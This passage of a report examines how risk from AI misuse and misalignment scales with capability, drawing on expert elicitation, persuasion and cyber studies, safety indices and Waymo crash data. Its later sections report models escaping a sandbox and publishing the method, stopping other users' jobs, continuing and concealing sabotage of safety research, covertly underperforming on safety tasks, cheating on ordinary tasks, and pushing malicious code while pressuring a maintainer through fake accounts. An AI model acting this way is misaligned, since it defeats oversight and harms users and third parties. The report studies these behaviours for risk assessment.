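Each answer consists of four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. Experts answer alone, discuss their reasons and answer again, without having to agree. A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible losses per year. Because each draw uses only one expert, it never combines an optimist's estimate of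 the number of attackers with a pessimist's estimate of their chance of success.

Asking experts for these estimates takes a lot of work. One type of attack had ten quantities to estimate at five levels, so every expert had to give fifty answers, each made up of four numbers. SaferAI's summary of the project, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, puts one such exercise at $10,000 and eight weeks. For most attacks, the researchers therefore asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented cybersecurity specialists instead. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

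### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine attacks. It compared a baseline without useful AI, the best AI of late 2025, and a "saturated" level at which AI can reliably do all the tasks in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench uses real flaws in published software.

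To use the curves, they had to decide which level the AI of late 2025 had reached, which was awkward because its abilities were uneven. They ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest. The best system they knew of had solved the tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st, and these ranks add up to 113. They then added the ranks from 1 upwards for as long as the total stayed below 113. Since 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105, and adding 15 would take the total past 113, they treated the system as able to do the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. The experts' estimates therefore describe a system with more even abilities than the real one.

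The table shows how the estimates for late-2025 AI compare with the baseline.

| Attack | Attackers | Expected harm | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud by email | Lone amateurs | Higher, by the largest factor | Higher |
| Data theft using bought passwords | One to three people | Higher | Not higher |
| Theft and sale of passwords | One to three people | Higher | Higher |
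| Flooding a service with traffic | About ten professionals | Higher | Higher |
| Ransomware against a small firm | About ten professionals | Higher | Higher |
| Ransomware against a large firm | About ten professionals | Lower | Higher |
| Sabotage of a regional power network | Leading institutions | Higher | Higher |
| Sabotage of a multi-state power network | Leading institutions | Higher | Higher |
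| Espionage against a defence company | A top state unit | Lower | Not higher |

Expected harm rose in seven of the nine cases, and the estimates were higher again at the saturated level. Expected harm from invoice fraud rose most because existing models could already write personalised emails and gather information about the recipients. The increases did not vary steadily with attackers' skill, so the estimates don't support the common belief that AI mainly helps the least able attackers. None of the four factors (attackers, attempts, success and damage) accounted for most of the increase across the nine attacks.

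Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays. For attacks on small firms, for example, the baseline assumes that ten criminal groups each make 200 attacks a year, that 6.4% of attacks succeed, and that each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. The expected losses are therefore about $102 million a year.

Even this baseline is uncertain. For firms of all sizes, the average ransom payment implied by one security company's survey was about four times another company's figure. As a check, Murray and colleagues scaled up the ransom income in their model to all the people thought to carry out such attacks and got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. To test the review process, they also secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, and he objected to all three. Both checks are encouraging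 about the baseline, but they don't test how much AI adds to it.

The simulated experts' estimates of the total yearly loss from attacks on small firms were as follows.

| AI available to attackers | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Saturated | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |
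| Factor of increase | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

A curve plotted from the low estimates is twice as steep as one plotted from the high estimates. The baseline of $102 million is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million in the first row is the peak of a very skewed distribution whose average is far higher, so the similarity of the two figures doesn't show that AI added nothing.

### Why some estimates fell

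The simulated experts reasoned that AI could make spies and ransomware groups less dangerous because the tools of 2025 could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They thought that a top state unit would mostly avoid these problems, but small reductions in several factors of the risk estimate multiply into a larger overall reduction.

Murray and colleagues point to a second cause, which has nothing to do with AI. For quantities such as damage, they calculated the average from a formula that also includes the ends of the range:

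$$\text{average} = \frac{\text{lowest} + 4 \times \text{most likely} + \text{highest}}{6}$$

Suppose the baseline for some quantity is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 5 to 60. Its weighted average is (5 + 4 × 10 + 60) / 6 = 17.5. A simulated expert then says AI would raise the most likely value to 11, with a range from 8 to 14. The new average is (8 + 4 × 11 + 14) / 6 = 11. The estimate of risk has fallen by more than a third, although the expert thought AI would make things slightly worse.

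The simulated experts often gave narrower and more even ranges than the baseline, which probably explains at least part of the apparent decreases. These decreases are weak evidence that risk actually falls at intermediate capability levels.

### Human and simulated experts

Nine of the 43 human experts the researchers approached also gave estimates for the model of ransomware attacks on small firms. It is the only one of the nine models with both kinds of estimate.

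The simulated experts' estimates of the chance that each step succeeds were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower. Such differences multiply, so if two quantities are each 70% lower, their product is about eleven times smaller. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the simulated experts', in places by more than a factor of ten. If the simulated experts were equally cautious about the other eight attacks, their estimates for those attacks are too low.

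The human estimates of total risk rose with each step in task difficulty. The simulated estimates sometimes fell when the task got harder, which makes no sense if a model that can do the harder task can also do the easier one. But the humans saw all the tasks together and knew which were supposed to be harder, so some of their consistency may come from the questionnaire's layout. One human expert gave the same answer at every level. Another's estimate of one quantity was only a third of the baseline.

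The ranges experts give around their answers are also an unreliable guide to uncertainty. An expert whose answer is far from the others' should be less sure and give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern and found correlations from 0.08 (almost no relationship) to 0.8.

During the discussion, the human experts gave reasons for expecting different curves at different steps of the attack.

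| Step | Shape of the estimates | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | Flat, then a jump, then flat | Only the harder tasks resemble what attackers need here |
| Running malicious software | Fairly smooth rise | AI helps weaker groups first and stronger ones later |
| Gaining wider access rights | Slight, steady rise | Success depends mostly on the victim's defences |
| Locking the data | Flat, then a sharp rise | The step needs long planning more than specialist knowledge |

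These reasons are more informative than a single curve for the whole attack because readers can check each one separately. They also suggest that total risk could rise quickly if the curves for two steps rise sharply over the same range of capability. Participants also identified some limits that better AI wouldn't remove. For example, joining an established ransomware operation can require a deposit and a reputation, and what a small firm pays depends on what it can afford.

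### When models pass the top of the scale

When Murray and colleagues ran their final calculations in October 2025, they credited the best model with a score of about 50% on Cybench and the best system with 12.5% on BountyBench. Models have since become far better at turning software flaws into working attacks. The estimates for the "current" level therefore describe AI that is more than a year old, and those for the saturated level are probably a better guide to today's strongest systems.

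However, any model with capabilities beyond the end of the curve gets the same estimate as a model at the end. In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a critic doubted that benchmark scores reveal much about the likely impact of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model with strong hacking abilities. SaferAI agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation, and said it was adding more realistic tests and records of incidents.

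How steeply estimated cyber risk rises with capability also depends on the benchmark, even for a single attack and a single group of experts. The human experts' estimates rose much more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores, perhaps because BountyBench's tasks are harder and more realistic.

### Before and after a single capability

Researchers can define one worrying capability and ask what would change if it arrived, instead of asking about many capability levels. Halstead and Righetti (2026) did this in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in such surveys. A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Their study covers worms that destroy or lock data, like the two that caused roughly $1 billion and $10 billion in damage in 2017.

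They asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) to compare two situations. In one, AI doesn't improve further. In the other, a study finds that access to AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers create, within three months of full-time work, the rare kind of tool that such a worm needs. Respondents assumed by default that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards.

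The median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled between the two situations. Median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Between 17 and 21 people answered each round, and they disagreed considerably about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are.

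The case for a threshold here comes from history as much as from the survey. In April 2017, someone published powerful hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in both of that year's major worms. Halstead and Righetti treat this as an unusual natural experiment, in which a scarce capability suddenly became available and attacks followed. It is good evidence that the lack of one capability was holding attackers back. But the tools became available to everyone overnight, whereas AI might help 5% of moderately skilled hackers at first, then 10%, then 25%. The survey's threshold is a point the researchers chose on that scale.

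The median expert forecast that AI would reach the threshold in 2031, and the median superforecaster said 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think these forecasts, made before Mythos, look conservative. They don't consider the threshold met, because Mythos had not been publicly released without strong safeguards when they wrote, but they find it hard to rule out that such a release would meet it. A low estimate of near-term risk is less reassuring if the forecaster expected the capability to arrive too late, though the forecaster could still be right about its consequences.

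The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that keeping the model behind a company's protections would reduce the risk, as would giving trusted defenders access four months before a general release. Individual respondents disagreed widely about how much these safeguards would help. Some expected the protections to stop mainly unskilled attackers, and some doubted that four months would be long enough.

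### Overall ratings from developers

AI companies also publish judgements about their own systems, usually in words rather than numbers. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low". In October, METR reviewed the part about misaligned models, and its best guess was that "low" was right. It gave the models' limited capabilities as the main reason, ahead of safeguards or training.

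Like the ranked severity levels in MIT's survey, the change shows the direction but not the size. METR's reason is more useful for a risk curve. If a rating is low mainly because the models can't yet do enough damage, it will stop being justified as they improve, unless something else keeps the risk low.

### One large question or many small ones

The critic of SaferAI's summary had a more basic objection. He thought experts would give better estimates if researchers described a model to them and asked directly for the total yearly damage. The number of attacks might rise sharply once an attack becomes profitable, and defenders might spend more once they start losing money. Multiplying separately estimated factors leaves out both effects.

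SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to think about and agree on them more readily, whereas with one broad question each expert may picture a different attack. The critic answered that this agreement could be misleading. If experts agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and the organisers have already decided that for them.

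He seems right about the total. SaferAI accepts that its models treat the factors as independent and the defences as fixed, and that it hasn't yet compared the results with real incidents. The small questions are still better for finding out why people disagree, as the pilot showed, and for deciding which step to defend.

Halstead and Righetti used both methods. Their step-by-step model implied that the new capability would add roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. The direct estimates implied a three- to fivefold increase in risk. The two results were of the same order of magnitude, which is somewhat reassuring, although the respondents had all read an earlier version of the report.

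Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and reported in 2026 that there is no consensus on which methods for assessing AI risk are state of the art. This is awkward for developers, who are asked to use "state of the art" methods under the EU AI Act's code of practice, which doesn't define the term. The nuclear and aerospace industries have well-established methods, but these work best when engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail. Engineers can't do this for a general-purpose AI system that people use for all kinds of tasks.

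SaferAI still takes encouragement from the history of nuclear safety. The first large study of reactor risk, published in 1975, drew heavy criticism, and the American regulator partly rejected it in 1979. Yet the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident that same year began with such faults. This is a good argument for publishing rough estimates along with their assumptions, though it doesn't justify trusting the exact shape of a curve drawn through those estimates.

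### Which curves fit the estimates

The pilot shows that little can be concluded from a few points. The table compares the averages of the three experts in the first group with two straight lines, each drawn from the first point to the last. One line is drawn with human time in minutes on the horizontal axis, and the other with the logarithm of that time.

| Hardest puzzle, in human time | Experts' average | Line on minutes | Line on the logarithm |
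|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 32% | 43% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 43% | 52% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 58% | 58% |

The line fitted to the logarithm of minutes is almost exactly right at 42 minutes and far off at 123. The line fitted to minutes is closer at 123 than at 42, but the contrast is smaller. A step from about 40% to about 60% somewhere after two hours would fit as well as either line. One of the three experts thought the 123-minute puzzle was more tedious than difficult, so the dip may come from how the puzzles were ranked.

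The worm survey has only two points, so it can support a claim about their ratio but not about the shape of the curve.

The ransomware estimates cover more capability levels, but their ranges are very wide. The ranges for late-2025 and saturated AI are consistent with no change, at $200 million a year, and with a rise from $20 million to $2 billion. Comparing the ranges this way exaggerates the uncertainty about the increase, because an expert who believes there are many attackers will believe it at both levels. Researchers could calculate the ratio between the two levels for each expert and publish the range of those ratios, which would show the slope much more clearly than two overlapping bars.

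Expert estimates are even worse at locating thresholds. If a step in an attack becomes possible between two of the five tasks, the risk may jump there, but interpolation shows a gradual increase. If nobody attempts a kind of attack today, the baseline number of attackers is zero, so there is no ratio to calculate.

SaferAI's models also can't show whether risk eventually falls as defenders catch up. They keep defences fixed while attackers' AI improves, and they assume attackers have full access to their AI's capabilities. A curve that rises all the way to the saturated level is therefore no evidence against a later decline in risk.

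## Tests on AI systems of different capability

Experts have to imagine what a stronger model would change, but researchers can also give weaker and stronger models the same task and measure the difference. These tests usually measure one contributor to harm, such as a changed opinion or a completed hacking exercise, so we still have to infer how harm itself changes with capability.

### Persuasion and computing power

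*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 language models in experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that tried to change their minds, then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group, which had no persuasive conversation. The study measured capability by the amount of computation (compute) used in a model's initial training, which varied by a factor of more than 10,000.

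Across all the models, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 points to the persuasive effect. After this initial training, developers train their models further in different ways, so Hackenburg and colleagues gave one group of openly available models identical conversational training. In this group, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points (uncertainty range 1.42 to 2.25). Among models that developers had trained in their own ways, it added only 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85). That range includes zero, so there was no reliable trend.

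If $P(C)$ is the persuasive effect at compute $C$, the pooled result means that multiplying compute by $k$ gives

$$P(kC) = P(C) + 1.59\log_{10}k.$$

Each additional point takes about 4.3 times as much compute, so doubling the compute adds about half a point. The relationship is a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic axis and a flattening curve when it is on a linear one. The researchers assumed a straight line when they fitted the data, so we can't use the slope to determine whether there is a threshold.

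The developers' own models show how little compute can explain.

| Model | Estimated compute (GPT-4o = 1) | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | 12 | 9.1 |

In a direct comparison, the two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points the trend line predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. Adding a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Compute is therefore a poor horizontal axis for this risk, because someone with a modest budget can build a persuasive system.

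The most effective models and prompts produced messages with many checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Harm depends on what a model argues for and whether its claims are true, and a curve of opinion change doesn't show either.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), used a similar before-and-after rating to compare current models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with people. The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

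| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction lowered the AI's result by 4.2 points, even though the models stayed the same. That is a larger drop than would be expected from the 2025 trend for a hundredfold cut in compute.

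We can't place the two studies on one curve because models in the first used one of eight persuasion strategies at random, while models in the second always used the one that had worked best. The second study comes closer to real consequences because it also measured real donations, and the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising them.

### Biological knowledge and help for novices

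For biological weapons, knowledge tests are easier to find than measurements of what people can do with the knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has its own set of biology questions. Biology PhD holders average 40–50% on them. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a model first beat that average in 2024, and later models have scored far above it.

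Concordia AI, which runs a platform for monitoring catastrophic AI risks, reports in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a summary of its report for the third quarter of 2025, that four models outperformed human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, the best model scored 71.5, below the experts' 79.

These results show that models know more than they used to. A novice might still be unable to use that knowledge, for instance because the hard part is careful manual work, or because the novice can't tell a good answer from a bad one. An uplift trial tests whether novices can use it. Researchers randomly assign untrained people to attempt a task with either an AI model or ordinary resources such as the internet, then compare how many succeed.

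A trial with one model measures uplift at only one level of capability. Showing how uplift changes with capability takes a separate group of participants for each model, and the groups must be large when few people succeed. If 5% of novices succeed without AI and 10% succeed with it, a trial needs about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Adding a second, stronger model means recruiting hundreds more. A trial that finds no significant uplift may have been too small to detect it, and a gradual rise across three models would be very hard to tell from a jump.

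Developers also run such trials. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports two, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. After its full assessment of known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic concluded that the model was more capable than its predecessors but that its profile was "effectively similar" for overall risk. Given its safeguards, Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. By this assessment, risk stayed roughly flat despite a large increase in general capability. The assessment assumes safeguards, so it is weak evidence about the risk from a model without them.

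### Cyber tests across generations

Cyber results have risen faster and on more kinds of test. AISI sorts its tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. In 2023, models could complete apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year of experience. In 2025, they began to complete expert-level tasks, which typically need more than ten years.

The years of experience only rank the tasks, so they don't establish a tenfold increase in two years. Completing a first expert-level task also doesn't mean that a system can complete most of them.

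Concordia AI's figures show how much the apparent speed of improvement depends on the test. All three rows give the best score of any model at the start and end of the same year.

| Cyber test | Start | End | Points gained | Factor by which the distance from 100 shrank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Knowledge useful for attacks | 68.9 | 88.0 | 19 | 2.6 |
| Exploiting software flaws | 55.4 | 91.7 | 36 | 5.4 |
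| Hacking puzzles (Cybench) | 25.0 | 40.0 | 15 | 1.25 |

Scores on the knowledge test rose by more points than scores on the puzzles, but the puzzle scores rose more in proportion (to 1.6 times the initial score, against 1.3 times for the knowledge test). Exploitation scores rose most on every measure. These numbers don't show how many real attacks would succeed.

In more realistic tests, a model has to link several steps to reach a defined goal in a simulated network. An early version of Mythos Preview was the first advanced model to complete an outside tester's simulated attack on a company, a task that would take an expert over ten hours. It did not complete another simulation, which involved the kind of systems that run industrial equipment, within the allowed amount of computation. The simulated networks had weak security and lacked many of the defensive tools that a real organisation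 might have.

This is good evidence of a new ability to attack weakly defended networks. All-or-nothing scoring partly explains the jump from no model finishing to one model finishing, but an attacker who needs to finish would also see a jump.

### Plotting capability against safety

Concordia AI plots models from 15 developers with capability scores on the horizontal axis and safety scores on the vertical axis, in four domains: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The most worrying models are at the lower right, where capability is high and safety is low. Concordia AI picks out the models for which no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score.

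The safety results come from several kinds of benchmark. Some measure how often a model refuses harmful questions about biology or chemistry. Another measures how well a model's protections hold against 31 jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or disguising a request to get past a refusal. A third kind measures honesty, which Concordia AI treats as an early warning sign for loss of control. The results vary widely. On one set of harmful biology questions, 15% of models refused more than four in five questions, and 35% refused fewer than one in five.

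Models that reason at length before answering scored far higher on capability than others, but about the same on safety. How much extra risk this implies depends on how one combines the two scores. Suppose two models both score 80 out of 100 on safety, but one scores 40 on capability and the other 80. Each lacks 20% of full protection. If risk is capability multiplied by this missing share, it doubles from 8 (40 × 0.2) to 16 (80 × 0.2), and the more capable model would need a safety score of 90 to bring its risk down to 8. If risk is instead the average of capability and missing protection, it rises by two thirds, from 30 to 50.

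Concordia AI also gives each model a risk index. Over the year, the highest index reached so far by any model rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. These figures can't show a decline because a record high can't fall.

The model families followed different paths over a single year, though all were tested with the same method. The GPT and Claude families stayed low in all four domains. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell in three of the domains, while Grok rose sharply for loss of control. Since all the families were becoming more capable, differences between developers must explain much of this variation.

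The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, leaves capability out of its index. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a score from 0 to 100 that averages six tests of risky behaviour, with separate rankings for capability. Separating the two makes changes in behaviour easier to see, but a weak model that agrees to everything can score worse than a strong one that occasionally does serious damage.

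A safety score also doesn't translate directly into protection, because attackers can try again. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, a fourfold difference. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would get through at least once with probability

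$$1-(1-0.014)^{50} \approx 51\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-(1-0.057)^{50} \approx 95\%.$$

The difference is now less than twofold. A developer that detects repeated attempts and closes the account after five would limit the figures to about 7% and 25%, keeping most of the original advantage. The value of a better safety score therefore depends on a safeguard the test doesn't include.

### A better-behaved model with greater risk

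Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both the best-aligned model it had released and the one that likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true if the propensity for misaligned behavior falls while capability and exposure rise.

A good deal of evidence supports the first statement. In a simulated task that tempted the model to overstep its instructions, it took destructive actions 0.3% of the time, less often than any earlier Claude model in the comparison. Its rates of deceptive behaviour and of helping testers with misuse were both less than half those of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. In internal use, automated monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. Anthropic found clear cover-ups by earlier versions of the model in fewer than one in a million coding sessions, and none by the final version.

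When failures did happen, they were more serious. An early version was told to escape from a restricted computer. It did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Another was asked to stop one evaluation job and stopped similar jobs belonging to every other user. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions.

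It explains this with an analogy to mountaineering. A skilled guide may be more careful than a novice, but clients hire the skilled guide for harder climbs in more remote places, so the clients can end up in more danger. A capable model likewise gets harder tasks and less supervision. Its methods are also harder for an ordinary user to follow, and it can do more damage when it goes wrong.

The calculation below illustrates the analogy with invented numbers. The new model fails a quarter as often as the old one, but each failure does three times as much damage.

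| | Tasks per year | Failures per 40,000 tasks | Failures | Average damage | Expected damage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old model | 1 million | 4 | 100 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| New model, same use | 1 million | 1 | 25 | $3,000 | $75,000 |
| New model, three times the use | 3 million | 1 | 75 | $3,000 | $225,000 |

In the last row there are fewer failures than with the old model, but more than twice as much damage. In general, let use grow by a factor $u$ and damage per failure by a factor $d$, while the failure rate falls by a factor $f$. Expected harm increases only if

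$$u \times d > f.$$

With the same use, the new model is safer because 1 × 3 is less than 4, but with three times the use it is riskier because 3 × 3 is more than 4. A company can change this result without retraining the model, by restricting who uses it or by checking risky actions before they take effect. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview to selected partners for defensive security work.

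Anthropic hasn't published values for these factors, so its claim of greater risk is a judgement that their product has increased. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) splits the question into whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", then raised its rating to "low" four months later. Anthropic is right that better behaviour doesn't guarantee lower risk, but how steeply risk rose between the two models remains unknown.

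Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, object to the analogy, arguing that climbers choose to hire a guide, whereas people who depend on AI are more like passengers on an aircraft in which AI is the engine. The objection is fair about who consents to the risk, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic. If anything, it is a reason to count more people among those a failure could hurt.

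Their other criticism matters more for the curve. Anthropic tested the model's alignment for 24 hours before wide internal use, but missed the most worrying behaviour, which only appeared in later monitored use. Anthropic explains that its automated tests don't imitate very long working sessions well, and that rare failures take many sessions to find. If short tests underestimate the failure rate, any estimate of expected harm based on that rate will also be too low.

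One test also gave the opposite result. In it, an outside tester showed models a record in which the models had apparently already begun to undermine AI safety research, then let them continue.

| Model | Continued the sabotage | Reasoning didn't match the output, among those cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5% |
| Mythos Preview, later tested version | 7% | 65% for Mythos Preview overall |
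| Mythos Preview, earlier tested version | 12% | |

None of the Mythos Preview versions began such sabotage unprompted, so the test measures what happens after a first failure that may be very rare. But if a model is more likely to continue a harmful course of action and conceal it, each first failure becomes more dangerous. A single number for propensity would not show this, because the model became less likely to start sabotage but more likely to continue it.

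### Propensities that move in both directions

Other comparisons between generations also disagree on whether risk rises or falls. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI gave models coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was meant to improve AI capabilities, and about 10% when it was meant for safety research. It didn't tell users that it was doing worse work. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

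The gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts about some tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, though OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. This harmful propensity increased from one generation to the next, but the evidence suggests that something in the training caused it and gives no reason to think greater ability alone did.

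It also makes the capability axis less reliable. Someone who tested GPT-6 Astra only on tasks labelled as safety research would have underestimated its coding ability by more than a third.

The UK AI Security Institute found the opposite trend. In a July 2026 test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario with other models. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often.

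They also said more often that they were being tested. A lower attack rate could therefore mean that the models had become less willing to attack, or that they behaved better because they suspected a test. When the institute told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the attack rate didn't fall. But a model that suspects a test may not believe this, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

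Models released at almost the same time can differ more than successive generations do. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In its reports from one week in November 2026, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, but 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest rate is 23 times the lowest. Cheating on ordinary tasks is only one propensity, and a model that rarely does it might still do worse work on safety research.

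### Why successive models are a poor experiment

To find out how capability affects risk, researchers would ideally change only a model's capability. But a new generation of models usually also has new training data, different safety training and updated safeguards. The table gives invented attack rates for a scenario like the institute's.

| | Old safety training | New safety training |
|---|---:|---:|
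| Weaker model | 20% | 5% |
| Stronger model | 40% | 10% |

With either kind of training, the stronger model attacks twice as often as the weaker one. But if a developer releases the weaker model with the old training, and a year later the stronger model with the new training, the public sees the attack rate fall from 20% to 10% and may conclude that more capable models are safer. Nobody outside the company can observe the other two combinations of model and training, which the company may never have built.

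The tests also change from one model to the next. Anthropic estimated that in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic hadn't applied this estimation method to earlier models, so the figure can't show whether such suspicion is increasing. Developers also add tests after incidents, as Anthropic did for reckless actions, so a newer model may face more thorough tests than its predecessor did.

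Release decisions also distort comparisons. A company that finds a model too dangerous may retrain it, restrict it or keep it private. Comparing only generally released models would then make risk seem to rise less with capability than it did across all the models the company built. For example, leaving Mythos Preview out of a chart of cyber risk would remove a point that might show a steep rise.

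The 2025 persuasion study gave models of different sizes the same later training, which removes much of the confusion about whether size or training caused a difference in results. Developers could do something similar by testing each model before and after safety training, and by running older models on every new test.

The result of a direct comparison between models can depend on the sessions used. Anthropic took real coding sessions, stopped each just before a model had done something destructive, and had both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview choose the next step. Mythos Preview was less destructive whichever model had produced the session, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model that was. The experiment supports the claim that Mythos Preview behaved better in those situations, but the ratio between the two models' rates of destructive actions, which a risk curve would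 need, is much less certain.

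## Records from deployed systems

Records from deployed systems show what happened in ordinary use, rather than in situations researchers chose for a test. To draw a risk curve from them, we need to know how many harms occurred, how much people used the systems, and at what level each system was operating when the harm occurred. Driving records come closest to providing all three, because miles are a natural measure of use and companies in the United States must report crashes involving automated cars.

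### Waymo's crash rate

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated Waymo's driverless taxis 4 for autonomy. The taxis are also at Level 4 on the driving scale, which means they need no human supervision under certain conditions. Waymo publishes its own comparison of the taxis with human drivers, covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
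|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The human figures come from police records for passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be roughly 74%.

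The reduction depends heavily on the city. Waymo's injury rate was similar in San Francisco and Phoenix (0.67 and 0.56), but the rate for human drivers was more than three times as high in San Francisco (6.71 against 1.95). The same system at the same level therefore had a 90% reduction in San Francisco and a 71% reduction in Phoenix.

An outside check is valuable because Waymo chose the methods. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and excluded crashes that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The sample was small, with 64 driverless crashes over about 50 million miles, and the researchers had to rely on mileage figures from Waymo,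 the only company that publishes them.

Empty cars complicate the comparison because they have nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty automated car. These empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injured someone. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes. Most of the reduction therefore seems not to be due to empty cars.

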